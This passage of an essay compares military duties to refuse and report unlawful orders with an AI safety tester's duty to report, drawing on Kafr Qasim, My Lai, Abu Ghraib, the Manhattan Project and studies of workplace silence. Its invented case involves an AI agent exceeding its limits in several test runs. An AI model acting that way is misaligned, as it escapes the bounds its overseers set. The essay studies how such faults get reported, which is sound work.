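1. He had a legal obligation to obey the government or superior in question.
2. He didn't know that the order was unlawful.
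3. The order was not manifestly unlawful.

Orders to commit genocide or crimes against humanity always count as manifestly unlawful, so the defence of superior orders mainly helps people accused of war crimes. In Articles of War's *Al Hassan Symposium*, Fin-Jasper Langmack explains this as a diplomatic compromise. Some negotiators wanted no defence at all. Others, chiefly the United States, argued that armies can't function if soldiers question every order, and that a soldier in the confusion of battle shouldn't have to choose between disobeying and possibly committing a crime.

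A soldier must therefore obey a lawful order and refuse a manifestly unlawful one. Some orders are unlawful in ways only a lawyer would notice. Article 33 may excuse a soldier who obeys such an order, but a soldier who refuses it has to hope a court will agree that it was unlawful.

### The black flag at Kafr Qasim

The best-known account of what makes an order manifestly unlawful comes from an Israeli military court. On 29 October 1956, as Israel prepared to invade Sinai, it imposed a curfew on Arab villages within its borders at very short notice. People from Kafr Qasim who were working in the fields didn't know about the curfew, and border policemen shot them as they came home. Al-Monitor (2016) puts the death toll at 49, including women and children, though reports from the time put it at 43.

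The court convicted eight of the eleven men on trial, including Major Shmuel Malinki, the battalion commander, and Lieutenant Gabriel Dahan, who led the unit in the village. Judge Benjamin Halevy wrote that manifest illegality must "wave like a black flag over the given order". Under this standard, a soldier must refuse an order when its illegality would be obvious to anyone with a working conscience, but he needn't look for hidden legal defects. Officers in some neighbouring villages received the same curfew orders but let people go home, which is good evidence that an ordinary officer could see what was wrong.

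The punishments were uneven. The eight were sentenced to between seven and 17 years in prison, according to Time's *Israel Day of Atonement*. Halevy spared them life imprisonment mainly because none of them had initiated the order. All were free by 1960. The court had also called the order of their superior, Colonel Issachar Shadmi, manifestly illegal, as JTA's *Military Tribunal Terms Shooting Order in Kfar Kassem Illegal* reported at the time. But a later court fined Shadmi a token 10 cents for bringing the curfew forward without permission, according to Informed Comment (2022), a blog citing the newspaper Haaretz. Part of the difficulty was establishing what he had said. Akevot, an Israeli archive that publishes documents from the case, notes that the inquiries disagreed about where the orders came from and what they contained.

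A researcher will almost never receive an instruction that meets Halevy's standard. An instruction to retest after launch looks like an ordinary scheduling decision, and might even be sensible. An instruction to delete the three runs and tell the regulator there were none is much closer to a black flag.

### What a soldier must report

A soldier's duty to report has a much lower threshold than the duty to refuse. The US Defense Department's main rule on reporting is Directive 2311.01, which covers its law of war program. VanLandingham (2022), in *Directive 2311.01 on the Law of War Program (U.S. Dept. Defense)*, traces it to 1974, when the department was reacting to atrocities by American troops in Vietnam.

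The Department of Defense's *DoD Law of War Manual* (2015) quotes the 2006 version of the directive, which required all military personnel, and civilian employees and contractors working with them, to report possible violations through their chain of command. They could also report to a military lawyer, the military police or an inspector general, and whoever received a report had to pass it on. Under the current version, from 2020, the unit commander has to decide only whether there is credible information that merits further review, not whether anyone broke the law. Ney (2020), in *Brief Overview of the Law of War*, adds that commanders must report alleged or suspected violations and take the measures within their power to prevent violations.

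A soldier may therefore have too little evidence to refuse an order but more than enough to report what happened. The tester's three runs likewise don't justify refusing to work on the agent, but they are credible information about a possible fault, and a rule like this one would already require her to report them to her superiors. Unlike California's AI law, it would also cover contractors.

How well the rule works depends on the offices that run it. GAO, the US Congress's audit agency, found that Africa Command, which oversees US military operations in most of Africa, was using outdated definitions of what its staff had to report. The command might not have known about every allegation as a result, even though the Defense Department had a reporting process and protected people who used it.

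### Hugh Thompson and Joseph Darby

On 16 March 1968, American soldiers killed between 347 and 504 unarmed villagers at My Lai in South Vietnam. Hugh Thompson, a 24-year-old army helicopter pilot, saw the bodies from the air. He landed between a group of soldiers and the civilians they were approaching, and told his crew to fire on the Americans if they began shooting. He then persuaded other pilots to help fly about ten people to safety, and his crew pulled a child alive from a ditch full of bodies.

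Thompson reported the killings as soon as he got back to base. His commander passed the report on, and an order to stop the killing went out to the troops. So his report probably saved people that day besides those he had flown out. But the brigade commander, Colonel Oran Henderson, interviewed Thompson and then reported that about 20 civilians had died by accident.

The truth came out because of Ron Ridenhour, a soldier who heard about the massacre from men who were there. He questioned several of them separately, and in March 1969, after leaving the army, he wrote to about 30 officials and members of Congress to ask for an investigation. He had only second-hand knowledge, like the capabilities researcher who heard about the three runs over lunch, but he treated it as grounds for an inquiry and sent it to people who could hold one.

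Only Lieutenant William Calley was found guilty of murder. He argued that he had followed orders, and the military courts rejected that defence. Thompson received death threats, and Mendel Rivers, the chairman of the House Armed Services Committee, tried to have him court-martialled for turning his guns on American troops. In 1998, thirty years after the rescue, the army gave Thompson a medal for it.

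Joseph Darby reported abuse without refusing an order. He was an army reservist at Abu Ghraib, an American-run prison in Iraq, and in January 2004 another soldier, Charles Graner, gave him discs of photographs. Some showed guards, including Graner, abusing and humiliating prisoners. Darby gave a disc to the army's criminal investigators with an anonymous letter, and soon admitted that he had written it.

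The investigators promised to keep Darby's name secret, but that May Donald Rumsfeld, the defence secretary, thanked him by name at a televised hearing while Darby was still in Iraq. People in his home town called him a traitor. The army told him it wasn't safe to go back, and he and his wife moved away. Courts martial convicted eleven soldiers over the abuse and sentenced Graner to ten years, but no senior officer went to prison.

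Darby did nearly everything a careful adviser would recommend. He had first-hand documents and took them to investigators inside his own organisation but outside the chain of command that had allowed the abuse. His report led to prosecutions. But his anonymity ended when someone at the top forgot about it or thought praising him would do no harm. An AI company's promise of anonymity to its testers has the same weakness, particularly when only three people know about a result.

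### Responsibility up, down and outward

In *Two Kinds of Military Responsibility* (1981), Michael Walzer argues that an officer is responsible upward, to his commanders and through them to the public, and downward, to the soldiers whose lives he risks. Both responsibilities follow the chain of command. He is also responsible outward, to civilians whose lives his actions affect. Walzer thinks this responsibility is harder to enforce. A general can discipline an officer who loses a battle, and soldiers can at least complain about one who wastes their lives, but enemy civilians have no place in the hierarchy.

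A safety researcher has a similar problem to a soldier's. She answers to a manager and, if she runs a team, to its members, but the people a faulty agent might harm are outside the company and can't question her. Her report is one of the few ways to bring their interests to the people making the decision.

Responsibility also increases with rank. Under the doctrine of command responsibility, a commander can be liable for subordinates' crimes if he knew or should have known about them and failed to act. Kuennen (2023), in *Developing Leaders of Character for Responsible Artificial Intelligence*, applies this to military AI. He describes a workshop at which students, philosophers and airmen discussed an AI targeting tool that had contributed to civilian deaths. They debated for half an hour whether to blame the analyst, the developers or the operator, until a young officer answered, "The commander."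 Kuennen agrees, because AI spreads responsibility across many people and the commander has final authority over its use.

That is a good rule for deciding who must answer for a disaster, but it gives people lower down no good reason to keep quiet, since a commander can't act on a fault he doesn't know about. The "should have known" part of the doctrine also matters for the senior officer in the invented company. If he never arranged for testers' results to reach him, he can't easily excuse himself by saying that nobody told him.

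### Estlund and McMahan on obeying a mistaken decision

David Estlund argues in *On Following Orders in an Unjust War* (2007) that a soldier can be obliged to obey a lawful order to fight even when the war is unjust. He compares the soldier to a jailer who believes that a jury has convicted an innocent man. If the trial was fair and the jury made an honest mistake, the jailer should carry out the sentence, because a system in which every jailer retried every case would be worse. Estlund thinks a democratic decision to go to war can bind a soldier in the same way if the process is reasonably good at finding the right answer, but that an outrageous order or a corrupt process has no such authority.

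Jeff McMahan rejects this in *Killing in War* (2009). He argues that soldiers who fight for an unjust cause kill people who have done nothing to lose their right to life, and that the procedures of the soldiers' own government can't take that right away. He also doubts that soldiers should trust governments so readily. At most one side in a war has a just cause, so if all soldiers trusted their governments, at least half of the warring sides would be fighting unjustly.

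McMahan and Estlund disagree about whether a fair procedure can settle what a subordinate may do to people who had no part in that procedure. McMahan's argument seems to me stronger when the subordinate is sure that an order to kill is wrong. Estlund's is stronger when the subordinate is unsure, or when someone else can still correct the mistake.

Even on Estlund's view, the researcher ought to report her bad runs. The jailer can defer to the jury because the jury heard the evidence. But if he had found a letter clearing the prisoner and kept it in his desk, he couldn't claim to be respecting the verdict. A tester who defers to the senior officer while withholding three bad runs is doing much the same thing.

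McMahan's view would allow a researcher to go further. Users and bystanders never agreed to let a company's board decide what risks they run, so she might refuse to work on an agent she has good reason to think is dangerous, even after a careful board has approved it. But her objection is weaker than that of soldiers in an unjust war, because they know that they will kill people and she knows only that there is some chance of harm.

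### Ficarrotta's doubts about a higher standard

J. Carl Ficarrotta, who taught at the US Air Force Academy, doubts that soldiers have to be better people than civilians, though some writers would say they do. His paper *Are Military Professionals Bound by a Higher Moral Standard?* separates two claims. Soldiers might have duties that most people lack, such as obeying superiors, or they might have stricter versions of duties that everyone has, such as honesty.

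Ficarrotta finds some support for both, but only within military work. Soldiers face unusual situations, though anyone else in those situations would have the same duties. Military units also can't function unless their members are brave and honest with each other, and failure can be catastrophic, so there is good reason to be strict about those virtues on duty. But this gives a soldier no special reason to be honest about his taxes. One reply is that honesty is a single trait, so a man who cheats at home will eventually cheat at work. Ficarrotta answers that people easily learn to behave differently in different settings, and points to honour among thieves.

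He is just as cautious about public expectations. The public's expectation that soldiers be exceptionally virtuous doesn't by itself oblige them to be, because it may be unreasonable, and public opinion can turn vicious. A role creates duties when people reasonably expect its holder to do something the role's function requires.

The argument applies well to AI. A safety researcher's honesty about test results matters more than most people's honesty because the company can't manage dangers if its information is false, and mistakes could hurt many people. That is a reason to hold her to a strict standard in her test reports, but not to demand that she be a saint, give up her private life for activism, or publish her opinion of every company policy.

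Ficarrotta also notices that even a Nazi could endorse standards based purely on military function, because an efficient army needs honest reports whatever it is fighting for. Similarly, a developer might require its testers to tell management everything, but then lie to the public about what they found. Its internal honesty would be useful and even admirable up to a point, but the duty to people outside the company needs another basis, such as Walzer's outward responsibility.

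### The American dispute over illegal orders

The duty to refuse became a political controversy in the United States in November 2025. Mark Kelly, a Democratic senator and retired navy captain, and five other Democrats who had served in the military or intelligence agencies released a video telling service members not to follow unlawful orders. They didn't name a particular order, but the Trump administration was then attacking boats that it said carried drugs and sending National Guard troops into Democratic-led cities.

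President Trump accused them of sedition "punishable by DEATH", according to Military Times' *Pentagon appeals order blocking Sen. Kelly’s punishment for unlawful orders video* (2026). Defence secretary Pete Hegseth censured Kelly on 5 January 2026 and began proceedings that could have cut his retirement rank and pay. Federal prosecutors sought charges against all six, but a grand jury declined to indict them. Two days later, on 12 February, Judge Richard Leon blocked Kelly's punishment, ruling that it violated his freedom of speech.

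The government appealed. Cole (2026) reports in *Appeals court appears poised to reject Hegseth's bid to punish Mark Kelly* that two of the three judges seemed sceptical of its case at the hearing on 7 May and pointed out that military academies teach the rule Kelly had repeated. The third seemed more sympathetic. The appeal was still pending in mid-September, according to RadarOnline's *Pete Hegseth Blocked From Punishing Mark Kelly Over Military Speech* (2026), and Leon's order remained in force.

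Neither side disputes that soldiers must refuse a manifestly unlawful order, but they disagree about what the lawmakers' video encouraged. The White House, quoted by ABC News (2026), said that the lawmakers were urging troops to defy lawful orders. The general rule gave limited help to a soldier watching the video, who still had to decide whether a particular order was illegal and could go to prison for guessing wrong.

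Leon also relied on the distinction between active-duty members and retirees. Courts let the military restrict the speech of active-duty members, but he found that none had ever extended those limits to retirees. AI companies, too, try to bind people who have left. The threat to Kelly's pension resembles the threat to vested equity in OpenAI's old exit papers.

### What the comparison gets right

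Large AI companies resemble armies in a few relevant ways, including their hierarchy. Vallini (2026), in *Guidance orders, coercive orders*, distinguishes criminal orders that guide a subordinate from those that coerce him. A soldier may obey because he believes his commander knows something he doesn't, or because he is afraid. A tester whose manager tells her to retest after launch may go along for either reason. If she is deferring to his knowledge, she can ask what he knows, but if she is afraid, she will also need somebody else to talk to.

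Soldiers and researchers also work with information that outsiders can't see, and both have been told, often correctly, that releasing it could help an enemy or a competitor. But secrecy hid the scale of the My Lai massacre for more than a year, so an institution's need for secrets doesn't justify letting its members hide wrongdoing from one another.

Divided labour also complicates both duties. In its first ruling on the defence of superior orders, in the case of a man who had worked for an armed group's police in Timbuktu, the International Criminal Court denied the defence to anyone who merely aids or contributes to a crime. Langmack criticises this because someone organising supplies in a distant command centre may find it even harder than a soldier at the scene to tell what the order is for. A capabilities researcher who improves one part of an agent is in a similar position. He may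 not know what his work contributes to, and the best remedy is to ask.

Finally, soldiers and AI researchers both hear that refusing is pointless because another soldier will fire or a rival company will build the model. This can be a fair argument against refusing, but it is a very weak one against reporting, since a rival's plans don't change what the three runs mean or who ought to hear about them.

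### The Manhattan Project scientists

The physicists who built the first atomic bomb fall between soldiers and AI researchers. Most were civilians who could resign. But they worked under army control in wartime and could go to prison for disclosing secrets. Many had joined because they feared Germany would build a bomb first.

Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist with the British team at Los Alamos, learned in late 1944 that Germany had given up its bomb programme. This removed his reason for taking part, so he asked to leave. Security officers accused him of planning to spy for the Soviet Union, and he had to show that their evidence was false. He also agreed not to tell colleagues why he was leaving, and they heard that it was for family reasons. He left that December and later won the Nobel Peace Prize for his work against nuclear weapons.

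Rotblat is the best example of someone who tested the argument about rivals. He accepted it while there was a rival and left when he noticed there no longer was one. But his departure achieved almost nothing as a warning at the time, because nobody who stayed learned why he had gone.

James Franck and six colleagues at the Manhattan Project's Chicago laboratory stayed and, in June 1945, finished a report that predicted a nuclear arms race and urged the government to demonstrate the bomb on a desert or barren island before using it on Japan. They described themselves as "a small group of citizens cognizant of a grave danger" that the rest of mankind didn't know about. They were claiming a citizen's duty, but they knew about the danger only because of their jobs.

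Franck took the report to Washington for Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, and left it with his staff. Arthur Compton, who oversaw the Chicago laboratory, pointed out in an attached note that the report ignored the lives a quick end to the war might save. A panel of four senior scientists, including Compton and Robert Oppenheimer, then advised that no demonstration was likely to end the war. Stimson may never have read the report. Compton's objection was serious and he was entitled to make it, but the writers had no chance to answer it.

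Leo Szilard, who had helped start the project and had signed Franck's report, tried again in July with a petition to President Truman. He and 69 colleagues asked Truman not to use the bomb unless he had published detailed surrender terms and Japan had refused them. Szilard sent the petition through official channels to protect the signers. It passed from Compton to an army colonel and then to General Leslie Groves, the project's military head, who held it until 1 August, five days before the first bomb fell on Hiroshima. Truman was abroad and almost certainly never saw it.

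We can't know whether Truman would have changed his mind, and he had other advisers who knew the arguments. Still, both documents went up the chain through people who disagreed with them. An AI researcher who sends a concern through her manager takes the same risk, so she has good reason to send the senior officer a copy and ask him to confirm that he has read it.

The tester's message is also more likely to change something than the Chicago scientists' petition was, because it reports a finding and the senior officer doesn't know about the three runs. The petition expressed an opinion about a decision, and the officials who received it already knew what the bomb could do.

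### Where the comparison breaks

A soldier's duties to refuse and to report depend on features of military life. AI companies lack some of these features, and this affects the two duties differently.

| How the researcher differs from a soldier | Her duty to refuse | Her duty to report |
|---|---|---|
| She may quit | Stronger | Slightly stronger |
| She faces no court martial | Stronger | Little change |
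| She serves a private firm | Stronger | Stronger |
| No law defines a manifestly wrong instruction | Weaker | Little change |
| No general law requires her to report | No change | Weaker |

A researcher can usually resign, whereas a soldier who leaves his unit is a deserter. Under the Nuremberg principle, responsibility depends on whether a moral choice was possible. A researcher nearly always has such a choice, even if a visa or a large equity grant makes it painful, so she can't say that she had to do the work. Her freedom to leave also makes her duty to report slightly stronger, because she has chosen to keep a job in which other people rely on her results. But resigning is not a substitute for reporting, as Rotblat's case shows.

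A soldier who wrongly refuses an order risks a court martial and prison, so he has reason to want near certainty first. A researcher who wrongly refuses a task may lose her job, which is much less bad than prison, so she can reasonably refuse on weaker evidence. Reporting is different because soldiers don't commit an offence by making an honest report to an inspector general, though as Darby discovered, neighbours and comrades may impose the heaviest penalties. AI researchers can expect something similar from colleagues, and their employers can dismiss them more easily than an army can dismiss a soldier.

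The biggest difference is that the researcher works for a private firm. Estlund asks the soldier to defer to a decision that elected leaders made on behalf of everyone it affects, or at least their own citizens. No electorate chose an AI company's directors, and they have a financial interest in launching its products. The researcher therefore has less reason than a soldier to treat their decision to launch as final when it endangers outsiders.

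An army also has its own police, lawyers and inspectors who don't answer to the commander under suspicion, so Darby could bypass his superiors by going to another army office on the same base. Few companies have investigators that independent, so a researcher may have to go to a regulator instead. But she doesn't act in the public's name as a soldier does, so her duty to report outside the company doesn't extend to telling a newspaper about every disagreement.

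However, the lack of a legal test makes a researcher's duty to refuse less clear than a soldier's. A soldier ordered to shoot prisoners knows he must refuse, but researchers have no comparable list of forbidden instructions, and sincere experts disagree about which models are too dangerous to release. Until the profession agrees on some clear cases, such as falsifying a safety result, a researcher should be slower than a soldier to conclude that she has a duty to refuse. The uncertainty is still no reason to keep her findings to herself, because someone more senior with more information may be able to resolve it.

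The last difference weakens the researcher's duty to report by removing one of its sources. A soldier has both a moral reason and a legal order to report a suspected crime. A researcher usually has only the moral reason, plus whatever her contract adds. A soldier can also excuse himself to an angry comrade by saying that the rules left him no choice, whereas a researcher who goes over her manager's head appears to have done so by choice.

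A developer could supply most of what is missing by adapting the military rule. It could require everyone who works on its models, including contractors, to report credible information about a dangerous fault. They could choose between several recipients, and each recipient would have to pass the report on. In the invented case, the manager could still recommend a retest after launch, but he would have to send the senior officer the three runs as well.

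## Why do people who see a danger stay silent?

A rule that requires everyone who receives a report to pass it on has no effect until somebody makes the first report. In experiments and interviews since the 1960s, many people who noticed something wrong told nobody who could act on it. People are also bad at predicting whether they would speak up.

### The Amsterdam experiment

In *To defy or not to defy*, Bocchiaro, Zimbardo and Van Lange (2012) gave 149 undergraduates at VU University in Amsterdam a chance to report an unethical researcher.

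A stern, formally dressed experimenter asked each student to name a few fellow students. He described a study he had run in Rome, in which people kept in total isolation had panicked and some had hallucinated. Two had begged to stop, but he had carried on because stopping would have spoiled the data. He wanted to repeat the study on students in Amsterdam, and he asked each student to write an enthusiastic message persuading the friends they had named to take part, without mentioning the harm.

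A researcher left a student alone for seven minutes in a room with a computer, a mailbox and forms from a university research committee. She could use a form to tell the committee anonymously that the study was unethical. The researchers also described the situation to 138 other students and asked what they would do.

| | Obeyed and reported nothing | Refused but reported nothing | Reported the study |
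|---|---|---|---|
| What the 149 participants did | 76.5% | 14.1% | 9.4% |
| What the 138 others thought they would do | 3.6% | 31.9% | 64.5% |
| What the 138 thought an average student would do | 18.8% | 43.9% | 37.3% |

Only 14 students reported the study, and nine of them had written the message first. Of the 26 who refused to write it, 21 did not report the study to the committee. The researchers suspect that these students stopped paying attention to their surroundings once they had decided to refuse, and may not have realized they could do more.

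Fear of punishment explains little of this, because the forms were anonymous and anyone could leave without penalty. Several students who obeyed said they did so because it was the task or because the experimenter had asked them to. The experimenter had also told them that the committee already knew how much suffering isolation causes, so a form might have seemed to add nothing. That is a better excuse, but most of the 138 students who read a detailed description of the same situation still expected to report it.

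Bocchiaro and colleagues found no significant differences in personality among the students who obeyed, those who refused and those who reported. That is weak evidence that character doesn't matter, because only 14 students reported, which is too few to detect any but large differences. The researchers say a study would need more than 250 participants to detect personality differences reliably.

The rate of obedience also depends heavily on the set-up. Bocchiaro and Zimbardo (2010), in *Defying unjust authority*, told participants to make increasingly hostile comments to someone who kept failing at a task. Most refused at some point, and only 30% went along. Perhaps insulting a person directly is harder than writing a cheerful message that may lead to harm later. If so, AI testers are closer to the Amsterdam students, because any harm from a faulty agent would also come later. Silence may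 be even easier for testers, because the people at risk are mostly strangers, while the students were asked to put their own friends at risk.

### What employees keep from their managers

Unlike the Amsterdam students, who had known the experimenter for a few minutes, employees have to go on working with the people they might upset. Milliken, Morrison and Hewlin (2003), in *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence*, interviewed 40 people with full-time jobs in fields such as consulting, finance and pharmaceuticals. All took management classes part-time at a large urban university and volunteered for a chance to win a restaurant gift certificate.

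Of the 40, 34 (85%) remembered at least one time they had felt unable to raise an important issue with someone above them. Someone who had raised fifty concerns and withheld one would count among the 34, so the figure doesn't show what share of concerns went unraised. About half said they were generally comfortable speaking up.

People most often stayed silent about the competence of a boss or colleague, and next most often about problems with how the organisation worked. One in five mentioned an ethical or fairness issue. A man at a non-profit organisation said, "When there are holes in the research process, we generally don't say anything".

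They gave these reasons, and most people gave more than one:

| Reason for silence | Share of the 40 |
|---|---|
| Their own inexperience or junior position | 32.5% |
| Fear of a label such as "troublemaker" | 30% |
| A hierarchical or unsupportive organisation | 30% |
| Fear of damaging a relationship | 27.5% |
| Belief that speaking would change nothing | 25% |
| Fear of punishment, such as losing a job or promotion | 22.5% |
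| Worry about upsetting somebody or getting them into trouble | 20% |
| A distant or unsupportive supervisor | 20% |

Milliken and colleagues suggest why the fear of being labeled a troublemaker matters so much. Once someone has that label, her coworkers hear her next question as more trouble, trust her less, and leave her out of discussions. She then struggles to get the information and cooperation she needs, so her work suffers and her chances of promotion fall. A law against retaliation would do little to help, because all this can happen without anyone deciding to punish her.

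Of the 34 people who had kept quiet, 26 thought their colleagues also knew about the issue and felt unable to raise it. A woman at an internet consulting firm said, "Everybody knew there was a problem, but people didn't speak up." Many people there quit instead. Some Anthropic employees may have been in a similar position when they told their group chat that Jacob Coxon had said what they were all saying.

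The sample was small and young, and people may misremember why they did something years ago. Milliken and colleagues think any bias from wanting to look good would have lowered the figures, because business students like to see themselves as people who speak up.

Elizabeth Morrison, one of the three interviewers, later worked with two other researchers on a laboratory experiment, a survey of healthcare workers and a survey of employees across many industries. According to NYU Stern's *Why Employees Often Don't Speak Up*, they found that a sense of powerlessness plays a key role in silence. The interviewees had said similar things about being junior or thinking that nothing would change.

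### When other people also know

Nobody in the interviews said they expected somebody else to report the problem, but people may expect this without noticing. Darley and Latané (1968), in *Bystander Intervention in Emergencies*, tested for this in New York University psychology students, who took part as a course requirement.

Each student sat alone in a small room and talked over an intercom with what seemed to be other students. The intercom carried one voice at a time, and the other voices were recordings. One recorded student said he was prone to seizures, and later he began to choke and call for help. Some students believed that nobody else could hear him, while others believed that one or four other people could.

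Among students who thought they were the only listener, 85% went for help before his voice cut out, about two minutes after he began to speak again. The figure fell to 62% with one other listener and 31% with four.

The students who stayed in their rooms were concerned about the victim. Many had trembling hands or sweating palms, and they often asked whether the victim was all right. Darley and Latané concluded that these students were still deciding whether to help. They worried about overreacting and about ruining the experiment. An AI tester who has seen three strange test runs, with a launch nine days away, could easily spend a week similarly undecided.

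The experiment shows that knowing other people were listening affected what students in the larger groups did, but the students said it had made no difference. Interviews about why people stay silent can therefore miss some of the causes, even when people answer honestly.

A victim cares more about whether anyone helps than about whether each listener does. If *n* people each act independently with probability *p*, the chance that at least one acts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. With five listeners and *p* = 0.31, that chance is about 84%, almost the same as the 85% for a single listener. But the help would come later, because after 45 seconds about half of the lone listeners had acted, while nobody who believed that four others were listening had done so.

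In *Would I be Helped?*, Philpot, Liebst and colleagues (2019) studied 219 silent video clips of real public arguments and fights, which street camera operators had recorded in Amsterdam, Lancaster and Cape Town. In 90.9% of the clips, at least one bystander tried to calm things down or help a victim. Each extra bystander raised the odds of this by about 10%.

Most victims got help, although an average clip showed about 16 bystanders, of whom fewer than four intervened. Philpot and colleagues note that they did not test whether each person helps less in company than alone, so their results don't contradict the intercom experiment. They also counted even a calming gesture as help, and most of their clips came from nightlife and business districts, where some bystanders had probably been drinking.

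The situation at a frontier developer is more like the intercom case than the street case. A capabilities researcher who heard about the three runs at lunch can't see whether the tester has written to the senior officer, whereas someone watching a fight can see whether anybody has stepped in. The formula may also be too optimistic for a company, because colleagues influence each other. If nobody at lunch seemed alarmed, they may all stay quiet.

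He might also leave the matter to her because she is the expert. In one version of the seizure experiment, students heard that the other listener was a premedical student who had worked in an emergency ward. All five went for help, so there is no sign that they left the emergency to the premedical student, but five students are far too few to settle the question.

### How a warning sign comes to look normal

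The people in these studies at least suspected that something was wrong. Diane Vaughan, a sociologist, studied how experts can gradually stop seeing a warning sign as a warning. In her 1996 book on the Challenger launch, she called this the normalisation of deviance. It works roughly like this:

1. A system does something that its designers said it should not do.
2. Engineers investigate, find reasons to think the risk is tolerable, and record it as acceptable.
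3. The system runs again without an accident, which seems to confirm that they were right.
4. When a slightly worse departure appears, they compare it with the last one they accepted instead of the original standard.

In Vaughan's account, the shuttle engineers and managers were mostly following their organisations' procedures for reviewing problems. They came to treat damage to the booster seals as normal because earlier flights had survived it. Their silence differs from the kinds in the interviews because they didn't think they had anything to report, so an anonymous hotline would not have helped.

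Suppose the invented company's first agent exceeded its limits in one run out of 40, and the launch went well. The second did so in two runs, and that launch went well too. When the third does so in three, it looks like a small change from last time, although the original standard was zero. The manager who wants to retest after launch may honestly believe that a few such runs are normal for agents.

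A few good launches are weak evidence of safety. If every launch had a 5% chance of causing a serious accident, ten in a row would still go well about 60% of the time.

But relaxing a standard isn't always a mistake. The first version of a safety limit is often a guess, and engineers should change it when they learn more. Vaughan was also explaining a disaster that had already happened, and people in many other programmes must have accepted similar small departures without a disaster. A team can protect itself by writing down before the tests which results would delay the launch, and by comparing each new result with the original standard as well as with the last release. Newcomers and outside evaluators can also help because they haven't got used to the exceptions.

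### What software engineers do with ethical concerns

In *It's about power*, Widder, Zhen and colleagues (2023) asked software engineers whether they had ever had ethical concerns about a system they had to work on, and what they had done about them. Between May and August 2022, 115 people answered, and the researchers interviewed 21 of them. They recruited participants through Twitter, programming message boards, groups interested in software ethics, Stack Overflow's blog and a developer meetup.

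The respondents in Widder and colleagues' study had been writing code for 17 years on average, so they were much more experienced than the participants in the silence studies. Their most common concerns were about military uses, privacy, advertising and surveillance. Some proposed technical fixes or tried to negotiate within their company's incentives, and others resigned in protest. Even fairly powerful engineers often couldn't get their concerns resolved. Money worries, immigration status, workplace culture and company incentives limited what they could do.

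People with ethical concerns were more likely to answer, as the researchers acknowledge, so the survey can't show what share of engineers have such concerns or speak up about them. It is more useful for showing which concerns companies will listen to. One engineer noticed a fault in a safety simulation for lifting cranes. His colleagues took him seriously because there had recently been several well-known crane accidents, and they traced the fault to a data entry error. Another engineer, who worked for a payday loan company, thought the whole business was wrong. "It's not really a concern you can raise," he said, because he would have been asking the founders to close the company.

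The three runs are more like the crane fault, because the tester can ask for a repair or a retest without asking the company to change its core business. An employee who thinks nobody should be building such models will find it harder to raise her concern.

Olson, Fischer and colleagues (2025), in *Who Speaks for Ethics?*, surveyed 217 software practitioners through Prolific, which pays people to answer questionnaires. Women, people of colour and disabled people reported ethical concerns more often than others, and members of such groups also felt more able to deal with them. This is a little surprising if junior or marginal status usually keeps people quiet. Practitioners in general often lacked support. The researchers sought out women, people of colour and people from poorer parts of the world in their second round of recruitment, so their sample doesn't mirror the industry.

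In a larger survey, the research firm RIWI questioned 421 developers in 2024 for researchers at the University of Oslo and the Peace Research Institute Oslo, according to IT Brew's *What to do when faced with a moral dilemma as a developer* (2026). More than half said they had regretted the social impact of a project at their current company, and 74% said they would build a feature that would restrict "certain human freedoms or liberties". IT Brew doesn't explain how RIWI chose the developers.

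The example behind the 74% was a security feature that surveils citizens, which some developers may sincerely think is justified. But the Amsterdam students badly underestimated how readily they would obey, so the true share of developers who would build such a feature may be even higher.

None of these surveys focuses on frontier developers, and they provide little evidence on whether testers there know how to use their company's hotline or trust it. A useful survey would record whether each employee had a safety concern in the past year, whom they told and whether anyone replied. It would also report the response rate, because employees who distrust the company may be the least willing to answer.

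### Causes in the person, the role and the organisation

Silence can come from the person herself, from how the company has defined her job, or from the organisation around her. The table gives an example of each in the invented company.

| Level | Cause | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Person | Fear | The tester expects her manager to think she is difficult |
| Person | Self-interest | Her bonus depends on the launch |
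| Person | Doubt | She thinks the three runs may be harmless |
| Role | Unclear remit | Her job description mentions running tests but not reporting faults |
| Role | Belief that it is someone else's job | The capabilities researcher assumes that she has told the senior officer |
| Organisation | No channel | Nobody has told testers how to reach the senior officer |
| Organisation | No reply | Her last two reports got no answer |
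| Organisation | Punishment | A colleague lost his access to test results after complaining |
| Organisation | Drifting standards | Two earlier agents launched with the same fault |

When it is unclear why a tester stayed silent, one way to find the cause is to imagine changing one thing at a time. If most other testers in her position would have written to the senior officer, the cause is probably personal. If nearly all of them would have held back, but would have written if their job description required it, the cause is the role. If they would have held back even then, because reports never get an answer, the cause is the organisation.

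The levels also affect each other. Several people in the interviews by Milliken and colleagues had learned to be afraid by watching what happened to others. One woman knew that a colleague had already taken the same issue to the boss, who told the colleague not to expect any more. Her own reluctance came from the boss's response to her colleague. Similarly, a tester who never gets a reply may start to doubt her own judgment.

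The interview percentages can't show which level matters most, because people gave several reasons each and were unlikely to mention a drifting standard they had stopped noticing.

Distinguishing the causes of silence still helps in choosing a remedy. According to The Psychologist, a magazine of the British Psychological Society, Marcia Miceli and colleagues think organisations focus too much on protecting whistleblowers after they have spoken. They suggest also teaching staff what counts as enough evidence, discouraging colleagues from dismissing one another's concerns, and giving people more reason to think a report will have an effect. An AI company could do the first of these with a simple rule that any run in which an agent exceeds its limits is worth reporting.

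### From students to specialists

A safety researcher at a frontier developer has advantages over the students. She knows how to read a test log and has more than seven minutes to think. Her job is to look for faults, so she has less reason to assume that someone else will report them.

She may also find it easier to leave. In *Ethical AI isn't just how you build it, it's how you use it* (Widder, 2022), David Widder wrote that software engineers were in such demand that they could change jobs with little or no loss of pay. That wasn't true for some engineers who answered his survey that summer. By early 2026 the job market had also changed, and Andrew Duca, who runs a tax software company, told IT Brew that developers were afraid they wouldn't find another job. Leading AI researchers probably still have better prospects than most developers.

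Good job prospects mostly just reduce a researcher's fear of being out of work. They don't stop colleagues from calling her a troublemaker or make the senior officer more likely to reply. They may even make silence easier, because she can take another job instead of arguing. She also has far more to lose than a student with €7 at stake. Duca thought most developers put up with things they disliked because of high pay and stability, and staff at frontier AI companies may also have unvested equity.

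The experiments are therefore better evidence of why people stay silent than of how many do. Deference to authority, uncertainty and the belief that others will act probably affect specialists too, but we can't infer from the Amsterdam experiment that 9% of AI testers would report a danger.

They also don't show that silence is acceptable. When most people keep quiet in some situation, one person's silence there is poor evidence that she is unusually selfish or cowardly, but it is also no evidence that she was right to keep quiet. Most of the Amsterdam students left the committee's forms blank, although they could have filled one in anonymously in under a minute. Whether a researcher has an excuse depends on what she knew, what she risked and whom she could have told, not on what other people did.

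A researcher who knows about these experiments has reason to be less confident that she would speak up. Before the tests begin, she can decide which results she will send to the senior officer, and ask a colleague to check that she has sent them.

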